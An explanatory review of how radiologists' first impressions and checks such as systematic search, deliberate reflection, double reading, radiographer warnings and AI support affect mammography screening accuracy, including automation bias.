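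Even a first impression that guided the eyes perfectly would have limited value. If radiologists missed a fifth of abnormalities, and search errors made up 30% of those misses, as in the 1978 chest films, directing their eyes to every abnormality would help with at most 6 in 100. The real gain would be smaller, since readers would look at some of these and still not recognise them. A first impression is also weakest for the cancers that readers overlook in a full search, because these are mostly subtle, and Oestmann's radiologists detected far fewer subtle cancers than obvious ones in a glimpse.

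A sense that a breast looks abnormal, even without a location, could affect the other kinds of miss. Besides searching longer, the reader might recall the woman because of a doubtful spot that would otherwise seem harmless. Such spots may be common, since *Radiological review of prior screening mammograms of screen-detected breast cancer* reports that up to half of breast cancers show something on an earlier mammogram, ranging from minor marks that looked benign to obvious misses. But many healthy breasts also have minor marks that look benign, so more suspicious readers would recall more healthy women too.

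## Checking the first impression

A first impression can lead a radiologist to miss an abnormality or see one that isn't there. To limit these errors, the radiologist can search the image in a fixed order, deliberately reconsider the impression, or compare it with the judgment of another person or a computer. Each of these checks takes time and can lead the radiologist to abandon a correct impression as well as a mistaken one.

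Suppose that a share p of first impressions are right, and that a check corrects a share g of the wrong ones but spoils a share s of the right ones. The change in accuracy is then

(1 − p) × g − p × s

Suppose a check corrects 30% of wrong first impressions (g) and spoils 5% of right ones (s). It raises accuracy by 12.5 percentage points when half of the first impressions are right, but lowers it by 1.5 points when 90% are right. So the same check can help with hard cases and do harm with easy ones.

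### Searching in a fixed order

Radiology textbooks tell students to inspect a chest film in a set order, such as windpipe, lung roots, diaphragm, heart, lungs and bones. The reasoning is that a routine makes readers cover the whole film, and that they miss less as a result. Kok, Jarodzka and colleagues (2015) tested both assumptions in *Systematic viewing in radiology*.

They first tracked the eyes of 11 final-year medical students, 10 residents and 9 radiologists on five normal chest films. They divided each film into 49 squares and compared the order in which each person's eyes reached the squares on different films. A score of 0 meant an identical route every time, and 1 meant routes with nothing in common. The radiologists averaged 0.85 and the students 0.89. The difference was significant, but neither group came close to following a fixed route, although most radiologists say they use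 one. The radiologists looked at half of the squares in 18 seconds and correctly called 91% of the films normal. The students looked at 63% of the squares in 40 seconds and got 75% right.

In the second experiment, Kok and colleagues randomly assigned 75 second-year medical students to one of three 30-minute training videos. All three taught the same eight diseases. One also taught a fixed order for inspecting a film, another taught students to inspect each of nine regions in any order, and the third told them to start with whatever caught their attention. After practicing on five films with feedback, the students clicked on the abnormalities they saw in 22 new films, which contained 54 abnormalities in total.

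| Training | Squares covered | Abnormalities found | Films with no false click | Time per film | Time for the eyes to reach an abnormality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start with whatever stands out | 59.7% | 47% | 50% | 47 s | 6.7 s |
| Cover all nine regions | 66.7% | 39% | 57% | 51 s | 10.6 s |
| Follow a fixed order | 64.6% | 45% | 61% | 60 s | 12.0 s |

The students who followed a fixed order found no more abnormalities than those who followed their attention, and their eyes took nearly twice as long to reach an abnormality. Those who tried to cover every region found the fewest. The differences in false clicks and in time per film were not significant. Given the spread of the scores, the true effect of the fixed order on detection could be anywhere from a drop of about 8 percentage points to a gain of 4.

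The training was also brief, and the students did not follow it closely. Their routes scored 0.87 for consistency, compared with 0.89 in the other two groups, and they tended to abandon the routine when an abnormality was obvious. The experiment is therefore better evidence against teaching a routine in one session than against a routine radiologists have practised for years. However, Kok and colleagues cite work by Berbaum's group in which a systematic checklist made experienced radiologists less accurate, perhaps because it disrupted their habits.

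Looking at more of a film can prevent only the misses caused by never looking at the right place. Kok and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists looked at abnormalities for up to five seconds, and novices for up to eight, without reporting them. The training study that Waite and colleagues describe also supports this conclusion.

Kok and colleagues suggest that students should use a routine to check a diagnosis rather than to search for one. Their evidence comes from experiments with electrocardiograms, tracings of the heart's electrical activity. In one experiment, students did better when they trusted their sense that a tracing looked familiar but went through a list of features before giving a final diagnosis. In another, re-examining the tracing after an initial diagnosis improved performance.

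### Second thoughts

Silvia Mamede and her colleagues in Rotterdam turned checking a diagnosis into a procedure called deliberate reflection, which doctors usually apply to written cases. The doctor gives a diagnosis, then lists the findings that fit it, those that contradict it, and those that should be present but are missing. The doctor then considers an alternative diagnosis in the same way. *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis* suggests that finishing with one diagnosis before starting on the next may be important for the method to work. Costa Filho, Moura and colleagues (2019) report in *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration* that reflection has made doctors more accurate in internal medicine and general practice.

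Geoffrey Norman's group got a different result when they simply encouraged residents to slow down. The residents took longer but were no more accurate. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes two similar trials. In one, emergency doctors and residents did no better when they could work slowly and without interruptions. In the other, a slow-down strategy did not help trainees and senior doctors on cases written to mislead them. In *Diagnostic Errors*, a study of trainee oral surgeons, one group had twice as long as the other for a set of written cases. The group with more time spent 68 seconds on each case, compared with 52 for the other group, and made about as many mistakes.

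The experiments differ in what the doctors did with the extra time. Norman's residents could spend it going over the same evidence and reaching the same conclusion. Mamede's procedure makes doctors look for reasons why their first answer could be wrong, which is more likely to correct a mistake. Difficulty also matters, since reflection has helped mainly with complex cases, where p in the formula is low and a check has more mistakes to correct.

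Reflection does not always improve diagnosis, even in difficult cases. In *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, neither a short nor a long version of the procedure led to more accurate diagnoses than relying on a first impression. One suggested explanation is that novices already reason step by step, so their "first impression" was not a quick judgement. Another possible reason is that someone who does not know the right diagnosis can't arrive at it by listing evidence against the wrong one.

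Giving doctors unlimited time does not reliably help either. *A critical review and meta-analysis of the unconscious thought effect* (Vadillo, Kostopoulou and Shanks, 2015) describes an experiment in which family doctors diagnosed three difficult cases. Some answered at once, some after a few minutes of a distracting task, and some after thinking for as long as they needed. The three groups' accuracy did not differ significantly. Vadillo and colleagues also pooled four studies of whether doctors decide better after a distraction, and found no benefit overall. Experienced doctors did slightly worse after a distraction, though the difference could be due to chance.

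Doctors tend to diagnose faster when they are right, so their speed is not a sign of carelessness. In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, residents spent less time on the cases they diagnosed correctly and found them less complex. Hard cases take longer and lead to more errors, so telling doctors to spend longer on easy cases will not make hard ones easier.

All of these experiments tested diagnosis, mostly from written descriptions that already listed the findings. A radiologist has to notice the findings first. Reflection might prevent misses in which a radiologist looks at a suspicious spot and wrongly dismisses it, but not those in which the radiologist never sees it. It is also little help to a radiologist who feels that a breast looks abnormal but cannot say why, because there are no findings to list for or against the feeling.

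### A second person

Most European screening programmes have two people read every mammogram. In the Netherlands, two radiologists independently decide whether to recall the woman. If they disagree, one of them looks again, and a third may make the final decision. Gommers (2026), in *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation*, reports that in 2024 the Dutch programme recalled 2.3% of women and found cancer in 0.72%. But about one in four cancers is diagnosed within two years of a clear result. Gommers also cites research showing that double reading can lead to fewer recalls than single reading without missing more cancers. Two readers have twice as many chances to raise an alarm, but they can dismiss many false ones by discussing their disagreements.

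The value of a second reader depends on how often the two make the same mistakes. Suppose that each has the same d′, that the random errors in their evidence have a correlation of ρ, and that they add their evidence together. Then

d′ (pair) = d′ × √(2 ÷ (1 + ρ))

Two readers who each have a d′ of 2.4 would reach 3.4 together if their errors were unrelated, 2.8 if the correlation between their errors were 0.5, and still 2.4 if they always made the same errors. Real pairs gain less because they usually exchange yes-or-no decisions rather than graded evidence.

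Another person should be a better check on a hunch from a glimpse than a second look by the same reader. In Gandomkar's experiment, readers agreed with their own earlier ratings at 0.52 and with one another's at 0.31, so a colleague is less likely to repeat an idiosyncratic reaction. The second person need not be a radiologist. *Performance of Radiologists and Radiographers* (Chen, James and colleagues, 2023) found no difference in performance between radiologists and trained radiographers in the British programme.

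Programmes have had little success making the two readers' errors less alike. In an English trial, the second reader went through each batch of mammograms in the opposite order from the first, so that the two would not be tired at the same point. These pairs found no more cancers overall than pairs who read in the same order. Gommers paired Dutch radiologists by their past performance and found no significant improvement over random pairs. In a simulation, pairing people with similar false-alarm rates avoided more than 3,400 false alarms a year, but pairing people with similar detection rates meant that fewer cancers were found.

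### Warnings from the radiographer

Dutch radiographers also look for abnormalities when they take the images. If they see something suspicious, the radiologist gets an audible and visual alert. From September 2017 to May 2019, Geertse, Setz-Pels and colleagues tested whether these alerts help by giving them to radiologists in some months and withholding them in others (*Added Value of Prereading Screening Mammograms for Breast Cancer by Radiologic Technologists*).

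| | Warnings shown | Warnings hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 56,305 | 53,291 |
| Women recalled | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 6.5 |
| False alarms per 1,000 women (calculated from the counts) | 18.0 | 14.8 |

The warnings led radiologists to recall about three more healthy women per 1,000, with no measurable increase in cancers found. The study could have missed a difference of up to about one cancer per 1,000, which would matter in a large programme. It also does not show that the warnings are useless. Every six weeks, staff reviewed all the cases on which a radiologist and radiographer had disagreed and recalled some of the women. The figures include these late recalls, so a cancer that only the radiographer had noticed could still count as found.

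AuntMinnieEurope's *Do warning signals boost breast radiologists' performance?* reports that Geertse and colleagues therefore recommend moving the warnings to immediately after the radiologists' own reading, when they can still change their decision.

### A computer in the reading room

Having two radiologists read every mammogram is expensive, so researchers have tried giving part of the work to AI. The largest randomised trial of this is the Swedish MASAI study. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results for 105,915 women. In one group, two radiologists read every examination without AI. In the other, an AI program sorted the examinations into those that needed one radiologist and those that needed two, and marked suspicious places on the images.

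| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found at screening (calculated) | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers (calculated) | 82 | 93 |

Interval cancers are those diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last screening. The trial aimed to show that AI would not raise their rate by more than 20%. The confidence interval ran from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so the trial narrowly met its aim but did not show that AI reduces them. AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44% without increasing false alarms.

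Radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers, which accounts for most of the rise in sensitivity. In the trial, sensitivity was the number of cancers found at screening divided by the number found either at screening or in the interval before the next one. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Some would have been found at the next screening, and others might never have caused harm. Gommers notes in her thesis that the extra cancers were mostly small, invasive and not yet in the lymph nodes, and that low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts did not increase. This suggests that many of these women benefited from earlier treatment. If so, the AI group should have fewer cancers at the next screening.

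The trial can't show whether the benefit came from the sorting or the marks on the images. It also assigned the single-reading lists only to experienced radiologists. Most of the saving comes from dropping a second reading, so the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, could not save as much this way.

After Denmark's capital region introduced a similar system, the number of cancers found rose by 17%, false positives fell by 32% and the amount of reading fell by 34%. This before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised trial because other things may have changed over the same period.

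AI can also act as an independent reader. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, two radiologists and a program judged every examination without seeing one another's verdicts, and a consensus meeting discussed any examination that at least one of them flagged. Gommers reports that one radiologist plus the program found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with 4% fewer recalls. All three together found nearly 7% more, but required 46% more discussions and led to 5% more recalls.

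Sorting examinations by risk may also change how radiologists read them, a possibility Jeremy Wolfe raised in an editorial quoted by Hall (2025), in *Mammography Study*. If 0.4% of women have cancer and a program removes half of the cases as clearly normal, the rate in the rest is still only about 0.8%. Wolfe wondered whether radiologists would behave as if it were much higher. That could counteract the reluctance to flag cases that comes from seeing few cancers, but with more false alarms.

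### Where readers look when AI is on

Another Dutch experiment shows how AI changes a reader's search. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues tracked the eyes of 12 screening radiologists as they read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer. The radiologists read the mammograms first without AI and again at least seven weeks later with it. They saw the AI risk category as soon as they opened a case, but the marks on suspicious places appeared only when they clicked a button.

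With AI, the radiologists' AUC rose from 0.93 to 0.97, although the program alone reached 0.99. Reading time barely changed (29.4 seconds without AI and 30.8 with it). With AI, the radiologists' central gaze covered 9.5% of the breast rather than 11.1%, and they looked at the cancers for 5.4 seconds rather than 4.4. Their eyes did not reach the cancers any sooner, probably because most of them began with their usual search and turned on the AI's marks later.

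The number of readings in which a radiologist missed a cancer fell from 165 to 115. Most of the improvement came from cancers that the radiologists would otherwise have never looked at or only glanced at. These misses fell from roughly 71 to 34, while misses of cancers that a radiologist had looked at for some time fell only from about 94 to 81. The study was too small to confirm that the mix of misses had changed, but a mark on the image could plausibly help most with cancers that would otherwise get little or no attention.

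A reader who covers less of the breast might overlook a cancer that the program has also overlooked. The experiment could not test this properly, because the program did not put a single cancer in its lowest risk category. The results for its other categories suggest that readers moved towards whatever the program indicated:

| AI risk category | Cancers recalled, without AI | With AI | Healthy cases cleared, without AI | With AI |
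|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | no cancers | no cancers | 94% | 98% |
| Intermediate | 46% | 40% | 87% | 86% |
| Medium-high | 55% | 62% | 46% | 40% |
| Very high | 90% | 96% | no healthy cases | no healthy cases |

Radiologists recalled more of the cancers that the program rated highly and fewer of the four that it rated intermediate. They cleared more healthy women in the low category and fewer of the four in the medium-high category. The groups were too small for statistical tests, but automation bias, the tendency to follow a computer's suggestion even when it is wrong, would produce this pattern.

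In contrast, in the chest X-ray pilot *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, radiologists who saw boxes around suspicious areas found lesions sooner but spent longer on each film. The effect of computer marks on search may therefore depend on the type of image and on how the software displays them.

### When the computer is wrong

To measure how AI mistakes affect readers, researchers have to collect more mistakes than a clinic would normally produce. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) gave ten British screening readers 60 mammograms, first without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial program that marked any area scoring 10 or more out of 100. The program had missed the cancer in 14 cases, raised a false alarm in another 14, correctly marked 26 cancers and correctly left six healthy cases unmarked.

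On the 14 cancers that the program missed, the median reader's sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, or from ten cancers to five or six. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives a p-value of 0.002, about the smallest the test can produce with ten readers, so all or nearly all of them must have done worse. When the program raised a false alarm, readers did better with AI, and their specificity rose from 21% to 39%.

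Both changes could result from readers recalling fewer women in the second round, whatever the program indicated. If readers raised their threshold for recall just enough to explain the improvement on the false alarms, their sensitivity for the missed cancers would fall from 71% to about 51%. The rest of the drop, to 39%, would come from the program not flagging those cancers. This estimate is rough because it treats median scores on two different sets of cases as if they came from one reader. But the AI round always came second, so a general change between rounds remains possible.

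Low scores may also explain why false alarms did so little harm, since a low score may reassure a reader who was already worried. In one healthy case that AuntMinnie shows, the program marked three areas with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers had flagged the case without AI, but only two did with it.

The eye-tracking results only weakly explain the missed cancers. On the cases with missed cancers, readers made 0.44 fixations a second with AI and 0.47 without it. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.03), but a 6% drop in fixation rate is unlikely to halve detection. More probably, readers looked at many of these cancers and dismissed them because the AI had marked nothing.

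Lack of experience makes automation bias worse. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists assigned mammograms to categories of suspicion after seeing a suggestion that they believed came from AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, inexperienced radiologists chose the right category 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These figures exaggerate the harm, because part of each gap comes from right suggestions helping the radiologists, and no program in use would be wrong 30% of the time.

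In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, inexperienced readers rated 63% of scans without an aneurysm as unremarkable when they read alone, but only 23% after the program raised a false alarm. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable either way. Experience seems to protect readers better against a program's false alarms than against cancers the program misses, because readers can inspect and reject a place the program has marked, but a missed cancer has no mark to prompt a check.

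How AI gives advice may also matter. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and a scan. Some worked alone, and others saw advice from GPT-4, which newer models have since overtaken. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those working alone. Those who saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses were only 2.5 points more accurate, a difference that could be due to chance. When the model was wrong, radiologists who saw the list followed its top suggestion in 63% to 80% of cases, while those who saw the reasoning did so in about 30%. The experiment tested naming a disease, so its results may not apply to spotting cancers on a mammogram.

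### Whether AI does more good than harm

The harm from a program's mistakes depends on how often it makes them. Suppose that AI adds 6 percentage points to radiologists' sensitivity for the cancers it marks, as it did for the very-high category in the Dutch experiment, and takes away 32 points for those it misses, as in the British one. If m is the share of cancers that the program misses, radiologists find more cancers with AI than without it as long as

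6 × (1 − m) > 32 × m

which holds if m is below about 16%. In the British test set, the program had missed 14 of the 40 cancers, or 35%. The true threshold is probably higher than 16%, since some of the 32-point loss may have another cause, and the two studies used different programs and readers. But the calculation shows how AI can help readers overall while making them much worse on the cases it gets wrong.

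It also explains how opposite results could appear in *Radiology* a week apart. Pesapane's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads* contrasts the British experiment with a study in which AI raised the cancer detection rate of general radiologists towards that of breast specialists. The British researchers deliberately chose many cases the program got wrong, whereas a program in a clinic will usually be right.

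A clinic would need to know its own program's miss rate, which could change without anyone noticing. In an editorial on the British study, quoted in Hall's *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (2026), Paola Clauser points out that an update to the AI or the mammography machine could affect the program's performance. She recommends that each hospital regularly test its AI on a separate set of cases representative of its own patients.

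Another option is to hide the program's results when they are likely to be wrong. Sarah Verboom and colleagues developed a method that estimates the uncertainty of a program's assessment of each mammogram. In their simulation, the program decided the cases with low uncertainty and two radiologists read the rest. This cut the radiologists' reading by nearly 40%, with recall and detection rates similar to those of ordinary double reading. The method has not yet been tested in a prospective trial.

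### Whose opinion should come first

A computer's assessment is most useful if its errors are unrelated to the reader's. In the formula for two readers, anything that pulls the reader towards the program's result raises ρ and reduces the benefit of a second reading. This is the argument for having radiologists record their own impression before they see the AI score. The drawback is that the score can't guide their initial search, though they can still go back to the image afterwards.

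Gommers knew of no earlier study of the timing of AI support in screening, so she and three colleagues ran one with nine experienced radiologists. Each read the same 150 mammograms under three conditions, in random order and at least 18 days apart. They read them without AI, with the program's overall risk category shown immediately but its marks only on request, and with both shown immediately. The researchers deliberately included 48 cases in which the program had given a cancer a low score or a healthy woman a high one.

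| | No AI | Marks on request | Marks at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, all 150 cases | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| AUC, 102 cases AI scored well | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| AUC, 48 cases AI scored badly | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Average time per case | 32 s | 35 s | 35 s |

Delaying the AI's marks made no significant difference to AUC or reading time. Radiologists did better with AI when it was right and worse when it was wrong, regardless of when the marks appeared. But the experiment did not test whether forming an impression first helps, because the radiologists saw the program's overall result as soon as they opened the case.

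The radiologists' AUC for the 48 cases that the AI scored badly was below 0.5 even when they read without it, so they tended to rate the healthy women in that group as more suspicious than the women with cancer. The radiologists and the AI therefore made some of the same mistakes independently. Recording an impression before seeing the AI's score would not remove that overlap.

The evidence that timing matters for cancers the program misses is weak. The sensitivity figures for the badly scored cases are based on nine cancers, each read by nine radiologists, which makes 81 readings per condition. The radiologists recalled the woman in 22 readings without AI, 16 with marks on request and 10 with marks at once. The difference between the two AI conditions was not significant (p = 0.058, against a threshold of about 0.017 that allowed for comparing three conditions), and nine cancers are too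 few to settle the question.

Several programmes ask radiologists to look first, but none of them compared this with showing the AI's marks first. Danish radiologists are supposed to consider the marks only after evaluating the images themselves. In the German study reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, the software labelled examinations that it classified as normal with high confidence. As a safety net, it showed suspicious findings only after the radiologist had decided not to recall the woman. However, radiologists could choose whether to use AI for each examination, so the cases they read with it may have differed from those they read without it.

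The closest thing to a large test involved Dutch radiographers' warnings. Radiologists who did not see the warnings during their own reading raised fewer false alarms and found as many cancers. But those warnings came from people, and AI is now much more accurate than many older warning systems, so hiding an AI score might lead radiologists to miss more cancers than hiding a radiographer's warning did.

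Recording an impression first doesn't stop a reader from being swayed later. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, residents assessed mammograms alone and then reassessed them with AI. When they changed only their confidence, it was usually because they trusted the program more than their own first judgement. They gave that reason for changing the category of suspicion about as often as they said AI had pointed out something they had overlooked. Recording the first answer at least makes it possible to see which changes were improvements.

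Recording a first impression would probably not add much time. In Raat's experiment, radiologists going by their gut feeling took about 5.5 seconds to look at an image and rate it. If this added five seconds to each examination, a Dutch screening radiologist reading 270 in a day would spend about 22 more minutes. A clinic could reduce this by asking only for a click on "recall" or "clear" before the score appears.

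Wolfe's laboratory in Boston has run a test that comes close to combining a first impression with AI. According to its registration, reproduced in Syfrah (2023), 16 radiologists and trainees looked at each mammogram for up to five seconds and rated how sure they were that it was normal. They then saw the AI program's opinion and rated how willing they would be to let the program dismiss the case without a human reading. The registration gives no results.

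Recorded first impressions would also let a clinic track how well its radiologists read without AI. None of the mammography experiments described here tested readers without AI after months or years of using it, so these experiments can't show whether unaided skill fades.
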